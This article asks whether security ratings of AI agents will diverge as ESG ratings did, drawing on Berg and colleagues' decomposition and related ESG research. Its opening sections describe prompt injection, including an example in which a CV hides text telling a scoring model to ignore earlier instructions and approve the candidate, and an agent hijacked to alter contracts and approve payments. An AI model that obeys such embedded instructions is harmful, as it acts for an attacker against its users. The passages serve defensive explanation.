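# Will third-party security ratings of AI agents disagree the way sustainability ratings did?

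## What an agent security rating is and how disagreement between raters is measured

An agent security rating is an outside party's score or grade for how exposed an AI agent is to attack or misuse and how much harm could result. The practice is new. In June 2026, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 agents, mostly commercial products, using public evidence.

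Companies have been rated for much longer than AI agents. Credit ratings grade how likely a borrower is to default, and since the 1980s specialised agencies have also scored companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. These ESG, or sustainability, ratings often disagree about the same company. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies and traced more than half of the divergence to agencies measuring the same thing in different ways. Agent ratings could diverge in the same way, and researchers can check whether they do by using the methods developed for ESG ratings.

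### Agents and the ways attackers reach them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, browsing or sending email. The US standards institute NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent as at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model its tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists further parts, including memory and outside data sources. An attacker can try to get in through any of these parts.

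*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, points out that an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot usually does harm only when a person acts on its answer. How much harm an agent can do depends on its permissions. The six agencies describe a company that lets an agent handle purchasing, with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Security people call the damage an agent could do under an attacker's control its blast radius.

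The attack most specific to agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model treats that text as an instruction. NIST calls attacks of this type "agent hijacking" when they make an agent take harmful actions.

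The title of that article refers to an older attack, SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can stop SQL injection almost completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model can't, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C, one of the centre's technical directors, concludes that prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection nearly has, and advises designers to limit what the system can do after an attack succeeds.

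Resistance to prompt injection is a matter of degree, and an agent's permissions matter as much as its resistance. Testing is also difficult because an attacker can phrase the same trick in endless ways, and a rater who tries 200 phrasings learns only how the agent handles those 200. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that current evaluation methods may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions of use. An agent may also respond differently to the same prompt on different runs.

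Agents also have ordinary software flaws. The CVE Program's catalogue holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to its *About CVE*. Each vulnerability gets an identifier, a CVE ID, so that different parties can be sure they are discussing the same flaw, according to the programme's glossary. A rater can easily count an agent's recorded flaws, usually just called CVEs, but the count rises when an agent is examined more closely as well as when it is weaker. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to read a clean record as "unexamined, not safe".

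### Why buyers want a rating, and what a rater can rate

Developers publish little that would let a buyer judge these risks. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of their 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers had disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 agents, and there was no information about testing by anyone else for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on how a system behaves and how it was tested) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

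Someone may have run a test even where an entry is blank. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and letters to developers, ran no tests themselves, and got substantive comments from only four of the 30. For a buyer, though, an unreported test is much the same as no test. An outside rating is an obvious remedy, but a rater who has only the public record faces the same blanks and must decide how to score them.

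The rater must also choose which of at least five things to rate. One is the underlying model. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, runs RiskRubric, which gives a model a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F, based on automated attacks and published information about the model. A model grade is of limited help with agents. Nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an assistant that can only read documents may have the same model, and therefore the same grade, as an agent that can make payments.

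A rater can instead rate the whole product, either with its default settings or as a particular customer has set it up. The two can differ widely. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, requires a person to approve each action by default, but customers can also set an agent to run in the background without approval when their data changes. A rater who examined only the default would give credit for a human check that some customers have removed. For this reason, Neelou and colleagues recommend scoring an agent twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer runs it.

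A rating could also cover an agent skill, which is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that adds an ability to an agent. Skills often come from third parties. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of real ones, and that the damage from a bad component depends on the permissions it receives. A rating of the skill alone can't account for those permissions.

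Finally, a rater can assess the developer. Many developers hold certificates such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's internal controls, including staff access and incident response. Neelou and colleagues tell buyers to keep such reports separate from evidence about the agent's own defences.

These choices matter because control over an agent can be split. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot's Breeze relies on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot leaves much of the agent's design to the customer, who can't inspect the model. A rating of Breeze's security could therefore refer to the work of OpenAI, HubSpot or the customer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also notes that the appropriate defences differ between browsing agents, coding agents and conversational assistants. Two scores for the same agent are comparable only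 if both raters assessed the same part of the same version, with the same settings.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Two ratings can differ in three ways, which Berg and colleagues define with examples from sustainability (ESG) ratings. Scope divergence arises when raters cover different attributes, as when one agency counts a company's lobbying and another leaves it out. Measurement divergence arises when raters measure the same attribute differently, for instance judging labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of court cases. Weight divergence arises when raters give the same attributes different importance.

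An invented example shows how the three combine. Two raters score an agent from 0 to 10, where higher is safer. Rater 1 looks at permissions and resistance to prompt injection. Rater 2 looks at both and also looks at logging, the record an agent keeps of its actions.

| Attribute | Rater 1: score | Rater 1: weight | Rater 2: score | Rater 2: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection resistance | 8 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
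| Permissions | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Logging | not covered | none | 9 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **6** | | **6.75** | |

The totals are 0.75 apart, so a buyer would probably say the raters agree. We can find what causes the gap by changing one thing at a time, going from Rater 1 to Rater 2.

- Measurement: keep Rater 1's weights and swap in Rater 2's scores for the two shared attributes. The change is 0.5 × (5 − 8) + 0.5 × (4 − 4) = −1.5.
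- Weight: keep Rater 2's scores and move to Rater 2's weights. The change is (0.25 − 0.5) × 5 + (0.25 − 0.5) × 4 = −2.25.
- Scope: add the attribute that only Rater 2 covers. The change is 0.5 × 9 = +4.5.

The sum is −1.5 − 2.25 + 4.5 = +0.75. Each of the three differences is at least twice the gap between the totals, but they nearly cancel. If Rater 2 had given logging 7.5, both totals would have been 6, even though the raters would still have been three points apart on injection resistance.

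The split between measurement and weight depends partly on whose weights are used in the measurement step. With Rater 2's weights, measurement comes to −0.75 and weight to −3, while scope stays at +4.5. Berg and colleagues avoid favouring either rater by estimating one common set of weights for each pair. They also rescale all scores so that the average company gets zero. On a scale from 0 to 10, any extra attribute adds points and takes weight away from the others, so some of the +4.5 and the −2.25 comes from the scale itself. After rescaling, an average logging score would add nothing, and the scope figure would show only how far the agent was above or below average on logging.

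Some kinds of divergence are easier to fix than others, so it matters which kind dominates. Weight divergence is the easiest to fix, because if raters publish their scores for each attribute, anyone can apply a single set of weights to all of them. Scope divergence is harder, because raters would have to agree on a common list of attributes. Measurement divergence would remain even if raters used the same attributes and weights.

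### Statistics of agreement

A breakdown like this needs the scores for each attribute. When raters don't publish them, researchers use statistics that compare final scores, rankings or lists.

| Statistic | What it compares | Near 0 | Near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson's) | Two raters' numerical scores | No straight-line relation between the scores | The scores rise and fall together |
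| Rank correlation | Two raters' orderings | The orderings are unrelated | The orderings are almost the same |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Scores or labels from any number of raters | Agreement is no better than chance | The raters give almost the same values |
| Cohen's kappa | Labels from two raters, such as "safe" and "unsafe" | Agreement is no better than chance | The raters give almost every item the same label |
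| Jaccard overlap | Two lists of flagged items | The lists share almost nothing | The lists are almost identical |
| Kendall's W | Rankings from several raters | The rankings have no order in common | The rankings are almost the same |

Both kinds of correlation can fall to −1, meaning the raters order things in opposite ways. Correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness. If one rater always scores three points below another, their correlation is 1, but a buyer who accepts only agents scoring 7 or more could get a different shortlist from each rater.

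Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Berg and colleagues apply the rule of thumb that alpha values above 0.8 are good and 0.667 is the minimum for even tentative conclusions about the true value.

Kappa and Jaccard overlap matter most where raters flag problems instead of giving scores. Suppose two scanners each flag 10 out of 100 skills as dangerous, with only three skills on both lists. They agree on 86 skills, the three that both flag and the 83 that neither does, but two scanners that each flagged 10 skills at random would agree on about 82. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the scanners achieve, (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. The Jaccard overlap is the number of skills on both lists divided by the number on at least one, 3 out of 17, or about 0.18.

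Kendall's W can overstate agreement when there are few raters. It can't go below zero, and random rankings give a value of about one divided by the number of raters. Two raters who rank at random therefore get a W of about 0.5, which would be a sign of real agreement among ten raters.

### Agreement, accuracy and usefulness

None of these statistics shows whether a rating is right. If two raters measure the same quantity and get different answers, at least one of them is wrong, but raters who agree can all be wrong too. Suppose three raters each give an agent high marks because its developer says it runs code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. Their alpha is close to 1. If the sandbox has a hole, all three ratings are too high, and their agreement makes the error harder to notice.

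Testing a rating's accuracy requires comparing it with what happens later. Its predictive validity is how well it forecasts the outcome it is meant to be about. Credit raters have a fairly clear outcome to forecast, since a borrower either defaults or doesn't. Berg and colleagues give the lack of a similarly clear definition for ESG performance as one reason ESG ratings diverge so much more than credit ratings. Agent security falls somewhere in between. A breach is a definite event, but the public record of breaches is thin and uneven. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for only eight of the 30 agents they studied. Researchers also look harder at some products than at others, so a rater could predict published incidents fairly well just by predicting which agents attract attention.

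An accurate rating may still not help a buyer. If it gives every agent on a shortlist a C, the buyer can't use it to choose among them. If it covers only the default configuration, it is of little use to a company that intends to turn off the approval step. Disagreement between raters can be informative if they explain how they reached their scores. In the example, a buyer whose own systems already record everything an agent does could ignore the logging scores and see that one rater gives injection resistance an 8 and the other a 5. It would then make sense to ask each rater how it tested injection resistance.

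## Six sustainability raters and 924 companies

Investors who compare sustainability ratings have the same problem as the buyer with two agent scores. To find out why the ratings differ, Berg and colleagues asked six agencies (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) for their ratings, the underlying indicators and the rules for combining them. They also interviewed agencies whose descriptions were missing or lacked detail. Chatterji and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that such raters disagree about both what to measure and how to measure it, but they had only a small part of the indicators, so they couldn't work out how much each cause contributed.

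The main analysis uses ratings from 2014, the year with the most companies rated by all six agencies, 924 in total. KLD published lists of strengths and weaknesses without an overall rating, so Berg and colleagues subtracted the number of weaknesses from the number of strengths, as most academic users of KLD do. They then rescaled every agency's ratings to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Companies that all six agencies cover tend to have better ratings than the rest, so the results are less informative about poorly rated companies.

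### How far apart the ratings were

The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.55 across all six raters, below the usual minimum of 0.667. The average correlation was 0.53 for the environmental part of the rating, 0.42 for the social part and 0.30 for governance.

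Correlations like these make it hard to tell a leader from an average company. A company could score 1.5 standard deviations above average at Sustainalytics, which would put it in that agency's top tenth, and still be below average at another agency. In a December 2020 version of the paper, Berg and colleagues also found that an investor who accepted only companies in the top fifth of all six ratings would be left with 15, although a fifth of the sample is about 184. Another 23 companies were in the bottom fifth of all six.

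That is still far more agreement than chance would produce, since six random rankings would be expected to have less than one company in common in their top fifths. The raters agreed closely on some companies, including Apple and Morgan Stanley, and disagreed widely on others, such as Intel and AT&T. Berg and colleagues found no industry or region that accounted for the difference.

### Sorting 709 indicators into 64 categories

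The agencies divided sustainability in incompatible ways. Refinitiv had 282 indicators and Moody's had 38. Some agencies grouped their indicators into three broad dimensions, while KLD used seven. To compare the agencies, Berg and colleagues listed all 709 indicators and put those that described the same attribute into one category, even if the raters used different data or methods. Each indicator went into only one category. The researchers created a new category whenever at least two indicators from different raters described an attribute that no existing category covered.

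The indicators in the water category matched only loosely. Refinitiv had indicators on water use, water recycling and discharges into water, while Sustainalytics had one on water intensity and another on management programmes. KLD had one on water stress, and Moody's had a single indicator called "Water".

The result was 64 categories. Only ten, including energy, labour practices, product safety and supply chain, were covered by all six raters. Only three raters covered taxes. About 94 other indicators had no counterpart at any other agency. Many of these were Refinitiv's measures of economic performance, such as net income growth. Most of the others were MSCI's "exposure scores", which measure how much an issue matters to a company, separately from how well the company handles it.

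Berg and colleagues then averaged each rater's indicators within a category, which gave every company one score per category from each rater that covered that category. These scores can be compared directly, and in many categories the raters barely agree.

| Category | Correlation between raters' scores |
|---|---|
| Membership of the UN Global Compact | 0.92 |
| Separate chair and chief executive | 0.59 |
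| Environmental policy | 0.55 |
| Energy | 0.38 |
| Water | 0.36 |
| Health and safety | 0.30 |
| Taxes | 0.04 |

The first two rows concern facts that anyone can look up, namely whether a company belongs to the Global Compact, a United Nations initiative on responsible business, and whether one person is both chair and chief executive. Raters should agree on these almost perfectly, yet the correlation for the second was only 0.59. For some categories the correlation was negative. KLD's and Sustainalytics's scores for responsible marketing had a correlation of −0.5, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

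The raters agreed more on environmental performance as a whole than on most of its parts. Their environmental ratings had an average correlation of 0.53, well above those for water and energy, because a harsh score in one category often offset a generous one in another. This matters for agent ratings because a buyer who worries mainly about prompt injection needs a reliable score for that attribute.

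### Recovering each rater's weights

To separate the effect of weights, Berg and colleagues needed to know how each agency turns its category scores into a rating. They estimated this with a regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best reproduce the published ratings:

rating = Σ (weight × category score) + error

The sum runs over all the categories the rater covers. No weight may be negative, because a better score on any indicator should never lower the rating.

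This simple formula explained from 79% (MSCI) to 99% (KLD) of the variation in each agency's ratings. More flexible methods, including neural networks, did better only for MSCI, which uses different weights for different industries. Within a single industry, the simple formula explained well over 90% of the variation in MSCI's ratings.

The raters' weights differed a great deal. KLD's three most important categories were climate risk management, product safety and remuneration, while Moody's were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices.

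When a rater had no data on a company in some category, Berg and colleagues entered a zero at this step, which treats missing data as poor performance. Gaps in one rater's data can therefore add to the apparent disagreement over measurement. They can't explain the low correlations in the table, which use only companies that both raters had scored. But anyone who repeated the exercise for AI agents would have to decide how to treat missing data far more often, since more than half the safety entries in the AI Agent Index are blank.

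### Splitting the difference

The last step compares two raters at a time. For any category, call the two raters' scores for a company A and B, and the weights they give that category a and b. The common weights for the pair, p, come from fitting one formula to both raters' ratings at once. The difference between the two ratings is then the sum of three parts, as set out in Berg and colleagues' 2020 version:

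- Scope = Σ (A × a) over the categories that only the first rater covers, minus Σ (B × b) over those that only the second rater covers.
- Measurement = Σ (A − B) × p over the categories that both cover.
- Weight = Σ A × (a − p) − Σ B × (b − p), also over the categories that both cover.

When measurement and weight are added, the terms with p cancel, leaving Σ (A × a) − Σ (B × b), the full difference on the shared categories. The three parts therefore add up exactly to the difference between the ratings that the formula reproduces, which differ slightly from the published ones.

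Berg and colleagues illustrate this with the mining company Barrick Gold. Refinitiv rated it 0.52 standard deviations above average and KLD rated it 1.10 below. The difference between the reproduced ratings was 1.60, of which 0.41 came from scope, 0.77 from measurement and 0.42 from weight. Executive pay accounted for about a third of the total difference, because KLD scored Barrick much lower on it than Refinitiv did. On scope, only Refinitiv looked at taxes, which hurt Barrick's rating, and at the board and resource efficiency, which helped it.

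Berg and colleagues measured how much the difference between two ratings varies across all 924 companies, then calculated how much of that variance came from each part of the difference. A part can have a negative share if it tends to offset the others. Averaged over the 15 possible pairs of raters, measurement contributed 56% of the divergence, scope 38% and weight 6%.

The averages do not show how sharply MSCI differs from the other five raters. The second and third rows of the table are simple averages of the published figures for the relevant pairs of raters.

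| Raters compared | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| The ten pairs without MSCI | 23% | 67% | 10% |
| The five pairs with MSCI | 68% | 36% | −4% |

MSCI's exposure scores are the main reason. No other agency has anything like them, so they count as differences in scope in every comparison with MSCI. The most extreme pair was MSCI and KLD, where scope contributed 81% of the divergence and measurement only 17%. MSCI owns KLD, and the two probably use much of the same data. At the other end, measurement contributed 79% of the divergence between Moody's and Refinitiv, which have similar ideas of what sustainability covers. A single rater with an unusual design can change the average considerably, and the same could happen among agent raters while there are only a few.

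The raters used different weights. In the 2020 version, these differences moved a company's rating by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 for measurement and 0.48 for scope. Weight still accounted for only a small share of the final divergence because these effects partly cancelled.

Aligning the weights would therefore do little to bring the ratings together. Berg and colleagues aligned both scope and weights, using a list of categories from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which sets disclosure standards. After they adjusted for the smaller variation in the new ratings, the average correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.63, mostly because of the change in scope. The remaining disagreement was mainly over measurement.

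### Where measurement was worst, and the rater effect

Raters differed widely on environmental fines, clinical trials and employee turnover, but these categories had so little weight that the disagreement had little effect on the final ratings. Differences in measuring climate risk management, product safety, corporate governance, corruption and environmental management systems contributed most to the gaps between final ratings. Berg and colleagues suggest starting with these five categories.

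Some of the disagreement followed a pattern in which a rater that gave a company a high score in one category tended to score it high in others too. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, and psychologists know it as the halo effect. Part of such a pattern could reflect real performance, since a well-run company may do well in many categories, but then all the raters should see it.

To separate the two, the researchers first tried to explain category scores using only which company was being scored, which accounted for 22% of the variation. Allowing each rater to have its own general opinion of each company raised the figure to 38%. When they also allowed for companies being better in some categories than in others, adding the rater's general opinion raised the figure from 47% to 62%. The rater effect therefore explained about 15% of the variation in category scores.

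The true rater effect may be somewhat lower. The calculation allows each rater a separate opinion of each company, which adds 4,620 adjustable numbers, and these would fit some of the variation even if the scores were random. By a rough estimate based on ten shared categories, this could account for five to seven of the 15 or 16 percentage points, unless the published figures already correct for it. Removing those points would still leave a rater effect of about 10%.

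A second test checked whether a few categories could reproduce a rating. A tenth of the categories accounted for 75% of the variation in S&P Global's ratings but only 13% in MSCI's, according to Berg and colleagues' 2020 version. If a rater's categories mostly move together, the rating contains less separate information than its long list of indicators suggests. This may also help explain why weights mattered so little, because moving weight between two scores that rise and fall together hardly changes the total.

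Berg and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suggest some possible ones. Agencies tend to assign each analyst a set of companies, and an analyst who thinks well of a company may score it generously throughout. Another possible cause, which S&P Global described to the researchers, is that some raters don't allow a good score on an indicator if the company left the matching question on a questionnaire blank. A company that skips many questions then gets many low scores, however well it performs. Financial incentives could also play a part, as researchers have suspected for credit ratings.

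The rater effect makes averaging several ratings a weaker remedy. Averaging works best when errors are independent, and less well when one rater's errors for a given company all point in the same direction. A firm rating AI agents would run the same risk if it assigned one analyst to each product, because the analyst's favourable view of the developer could raise the scores for permissions, logging and injection resistance together.

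### How well the percentages hold up

The split between scope and measurement depends on how broadly one defines a category. Suppose Berg and colleagues had treated two indicators as the same only if they were identical. Most agencies don't share their raw data, so no one could have matched indicators in the same units, and every indicator would have belonged to one rater alone. With no shared categories, the sums for measurement and weight would be zero, and the formula would attribute all the disagreement to scope, even between two agencies that both assess water.

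The opposite extreme, a single category called "sustainability", would be just as unhelpful, because every rater would cover it and all the divergence would count as measurement. Berg and colleagues chose the 64 categories by judgement, as a compromise between these extremes.

They tested that judgement by sorting the indicators again into SASB's 26 broader categories. Measurement's share rose from 56% to 60%. Broader categories should increase that share, and the small size of the increase suggests that the main result doesn't depend on exactly where they drew the lines. Someone comparing agent ratings would have to make a similar decision. "Resistance to prompt injection" could be one category or several, with separate ones for instructions hidden in emails, web pages and documents. Using several would reclassify some measurement divergence as scope divergence, even though the ratings hadn't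 changed.

The results depend more on the method of calculation than on the choice of categories. Berg and colleagues also predicted one agency's ratings from another's and checked how much the prediction improved when they added information about scope, measurement or weight. On average, one rating alone explained 34% of the variation in another, and adding all three kinds of information raised this to 84%. Scope and measurement each added 14 to 35 percentage points, depending on the order in which the researchers added them, and weight added one to four. By this method, scope is about as important as measurement.

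In the first version of the paper, from August 2019, Berg and colleagues covered five raters, without MSCI, and 823 companies. They reported an average correlation of 0.61 and attributed 53% of the divergence to measurement, 44% to scope and 3% to weight. In the published version, scope accounts for an average of only 23% for the same five raters. The set of companies changed a little, but the number of indicators from these raters stayed at 641, so most of the drop probably comes from changes in the calculation. The safest conclusion is that measurement is a large source of divergence by every method and weight is a small one. It is less certain that measurement matters more than scope.

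Another concern is that the main data are from 2014. Berg and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2017 data, leaving out KLD, and measurement was again the largest source of disagreement. Moody's has since closed its ESG scoring business and now works with MSCI, according to ERM's *Rate the Raters* (2025), so a new study of the same six raters would no longer be possible.

Later work nevertheless finds similar differences in what raters cover. The OECD's *Behind ESG ratings* classified more than 2,000 metrics from eight rating products. A summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *Behind ESG ratings*, reports that the products used on average more than 20 metrics each for corporate governance but fewer than five for biodiversity. One product used 28 times as many metrics as another.

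Combining ratings has had mixed results. *Understanding ESG Ratings* (2026), a review of research since 2020, describes how Bissoondoyal-Bheenick and colleagues tried several ways of merging ratings. Reliability improved most in markets where the raters already agreed fairly well. The team found that Refinitiv and Sustainalytics agreed closely, but that MSCI's ratings correlated negatively with those of some other raters, especially on environmental questions.

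Ratings can also change within a single agency. The same review describes a 2023 study by Sahin and colleagues, who found that Refinitiv could alter past scores without saying so and that small changes in the data or weights could shift companies' rankings significantly. *Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026) tests whether a financial pattern that researchers attribute to ESG persists when they use a different type of MSCI score. Anyone comparing two agent ratings will need to know the date and version of each, because an apparent disagreement between raters may come from a recent change in one rater's method.

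### Different raters, different peer groups

Berg and colleagues treat a category score as a rater's assessment of a company, but many ESG scores compare a company with others in its industry, so the score depends on which companies the rater puts in that industry. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) examines this effect in the ratings that MSCI, Refinitiv, Sustainalytics and S&P Global gave 1,742 companies between 2013 and 2019.

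Refinitiv classes British American Tobacco with food and drink companies, while MSCI classes it with tobacco companies. S&P also has a tobacco group, but in 2014 it had nine companies and MSCI's had 36. Barrick, the mining company from the earlier example, ranked first of 26 in S&P's broad group of metal and mining companies and third of 12 in MSCI's narrower group of precious-metal producers.

Kim and colleagues found that a good deal of the disagreement remained after they averaged scores over whole industries. If raters had only made random errors about individual companies, averaging should have removed most of it. The typical spread between raters' averages for an industry was 0.23 standard deviations, about 42% of the spread for individual companies within an industry. For environmental scores, the figure was 66%. Raters disagreed especially about metal mining, where MSCI's average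 was 1.14 standard deviations below the mean and S&P's was 0.12 above it. This seems odd at first sight, because mining companies publish fairly standardised environmental data.

To find out how much of this came from peer groups, Kim and colleagues rebuilt Refinitiv's and S&P's carbon-emission scores for 2020 to 2022 from the raw data. They then removed the differences between the two raters one at a time and checked how much industry-level disagreement was left.

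1. With each rater's own method, peer groups and data, disagreement about industries explained 3.09% of the variation in scores.
2. When both used Refinitiv's scoring method, the figure fell to 1.00%.
3. When both also used Refinitiv's peer groups and the same companies, it fell to 0.11%. Differences in the raw data accounted for this remainder.

The third step removed 0.89 percentage points, or just under 30% of the original 3.09. The paper's headline finding, that peer groups explain 30% of industry-level differences in ESG scores, comes from this result. In a second comparison, with less similar emissions data, peer groups again explained about 30%, but the raw data mattered more.

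The 30% is a share of the disagreement about industries, which in this exercise was itself only about 3% of all the variation in scores. It also comes from one kind of metric and two raters. The scoring method was the largest source of disagreement in the first comparison, accounting for 2.09 of the 3.09 points, or about two-thirds. Kim and colleagues give this share as nearly 33%. Their copy of S&P's method was also imperfect, with a correlation of 0.74 between the rebuilt scores and the real ones.

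Changes to an industry classification that MSCI and S&P maintain together provide better evidence that peer groups matter. Revisions in 2014, 2016 and 2018 moved some companies into new groups. Industry-level disagreement was higher in the affected industries, by about a third of a standard deviation for overall ESG scores and by 1.27 standard deviations for environmental scores. Disagreement about individual companies within an industry hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if the peer groups were responsible, though the affected industries may have differed from the rest in other ways.

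Berg and colleagues' framework would classify most of this effect as measurement. Two raters could start from the same emissions figure, rank it against different companies and end up with different scores in the same category. Some apparent disagreement about a company's performance may therefore be disagreement about which companies to compare it with. Agent raters will also have to choose a comparison group if they grade agents relative to one another. A coding agent that can also browse the web might look safe among browsing agents and risky among coding agents, and a buyer could not tell from the grade alone which group the rater had used.

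### Whether ESG ratings should agree at all

Some people in the industry think the search for agreement is misguided. Diane Menville, head of ESG at Scope Group, argues that credit raters answer one question, while investors have many questions about sustainability. Some want to know how environmental and social problems could harm a company, and others want to know how the company affects the world. Menville's example is a maker of solar panels that pays its staff well but has its factory on a low-lying coast. It deserves a good score for its effect on the world and a poor one for its exposure to rising seas. The example is valid even though Scope Group provides ratings itself and so has an interest in the argument.

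Berg similarly wrote in a short 2025 article that ESG ratings lack a single measurable outcome and will therefore keep diverging. Berg supports standard disclosures by companies but warns that regulating how raters interpret them could hold back innovation. Whether ratings will converge is still an open question in the industry. ICMA's *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (2026), a staff paper from a capital markets association, lists divergence versus convergence among its key issues.

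The argument works well for scope and weight. One investor may care most about child labour and another about carbon emissions, and a single rating need not suit both. Berg and colleagues accept this and say varied opinions may even be desirable. They object to measurement divergence, because ratings ought to rest on facts that people can check. Raters disagree about whether a company's chair is also its chief executive, for example, and differing values can't explain that.

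But some measurement divergence is legitimate too. The 2020 version gives the example of gender equality, which one rater might judge by the share of women on the board and another by the pay gap among staff. Both measures are reasonable, and a company could do well on one and badly on the other. The 56% combines such differences with errors, halo effects and different peer groups. Berg and colleagues don't separate them, so the 56% is not the share of divergence that comes from mistakes.

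Even legitimate disagreement causes problems when people have to act on a rating. Companies get mixed signals about what to improve. Some loans now also tie the interest rate to a rating. Kim and colleagues describe a loan to the packaging company Crown Holdings whose interest rate changes by 0.025 percentage points for each notch the company's Sustainalytics rating moves. Another agency's rating would not affect that loan, even if it were well founded.

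Agent security leaves less room for differing values than sustainability does. Buyers can reasonably disagree about whether a leak of customer data is worse than an unauthorised payment, and so about how much weight each risk should get. But whether an agent followed a hidden instruction in a particular test is a matter of fact. If two raters ran the same test on the same version of an agent with the same settings and got very different results, differing values could not explain the gap.

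## How disclosure and company size affect sustainability ratings

Sustainability raters get most of their facts from what companies publish. A large company with its own reporting team can publish far more than a small one, whether or not it behaves any better. Researchers have repeatedly found that larger companies get higher scores. Some have also found that raters disagree more about companies that publish more, although one would expect extra information to reduce disagreement.

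### Larger companies score higher

Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2019), in *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, studied ratings from ASSET4, a Thomson Reuters database that later became Refinitiv's, using its 157 active environmental, social and governance (ESG) indicators. A company's score rose with its size, its resources for providing ESG data and the amount of data available about it.

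Refinitiv later said it had minimised the size bias. *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* (Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel, 2023) repeated the analysis on the newer data and found that the bias was still there. According to Mirova's summary of that work, *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, one extra unit of company size added 5.8 points to the score, compared with 3.5 in the 2019 study. The effect was largest for environmental scores, at 6.7 points, and smallest for governance, at 3.7.

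A unit of size here is probably one step on a natural logarithmic scale, so one more unit means a company about 2.7 times as large. *Sustainability Matters* (He, Lohre and van Zanten, 2025) used that scale in a similar model, with 20,693 annual Refinitiv scores from 2010 to 2022. Its estimates were lower, ranging from 2.4 points per unit with market value as the measure of size to 3.8 with total assets. A company ten times as large as another would therefore score about 5.5 to 8.6 points higher out of 100. That advantage is noticeable but far from decisive, since the scores had a standard deviation of 14.4 points.

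The effect of company size seems weaker at other raters. In MSCI's 2023 ratings, He and colleagues found an advantage of about 1.2 points out of 100 per unit of total assets, which was statistically significant only after they controlled for whether a company was based in a developed market. Companies in developed markets scored almost 15 points higher. *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (2022) reports a positive relationship of varying strength at every agency it covers. The relationship was not significant for many combinations of agency and industry, and a few extreme companies accounted for part of the overall effect.

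### Better companies or better reporting?

Large companies may perform better on sustainability because they can afford safety programmes and emissions controls and face more public pressure. But they can also afford more staff to answer raters' questionnaires. If a rater gives the worst score for anything a company leaves out, those staff can raise the rating without any change in how the company behaves.

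Suppose two companies both deserve 7 out of 10 on each of ten indicators. The large one reports on all ten and averages 7. The small one reports on only seven, gets zero for the other three, and averages 4.9.

Drempetic and colleagues explain their result by organisational legitimacy, the idea that companies need public acceptance and that the most visible ones work hardest to show they deserve it. This pressure could lead a company to improve its conduct, its reporting or both, so the explanation doesn't establish whether large companies behave better. The variation between agencies is more informative. If large companies behaved much better, all the agencies should score them higher by a similar amount, but their advantage depends heavily on the agency.

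Funken (2022), in *Theory and Empirical Evidence on the Accuracy of ESG Metrics*, examined Refinitiv's whole database of 83,827 annual records for up to 11,792 companies. Refinitiv deliberately gave unreported data the worst possible value. Funken concluded that severe size and transparency biases affected at least 75.1% of the yearly scores, and found no lasting link between the scores and later controversies. The scores became better at indicating controversies when Funken reweighted their categories and removed the part of the bias that came from the scoring method. This suggests that large companies had not earned all of their advantage.

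Funken's controversy data come from news articles, and journalists write more about large companies. Lowering large companies' scores could therefore make the ratings match the news better in this test, even if those companies deserved their higher scores.

He and colleagues found that companies with a corporate social responsibility committee scored about six points higher at Refinitiv than companies of the same size without one. The researchers treat such a committee as a sign that a company has resources for reporting. The higher scores fit the reporting explanation, but the committee information comes from Refinitiv's own governance data, so Refinitiv may also reward the committee directly.

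The main evidence from He and colleagues comes from a different type of score. Robeco, an asset manager, and MSCI both rate how far a company's products and operations help or harm the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). Larger companies did no better on Robeco's SDG scores, and by some measures of size they did slightly worse. The largest effect was equivalent to a loss of about one point out of 100 per unit of size, and it roughly halved when the researchers left scandals out of the score. The results with MSCI's SDG scores were similar.

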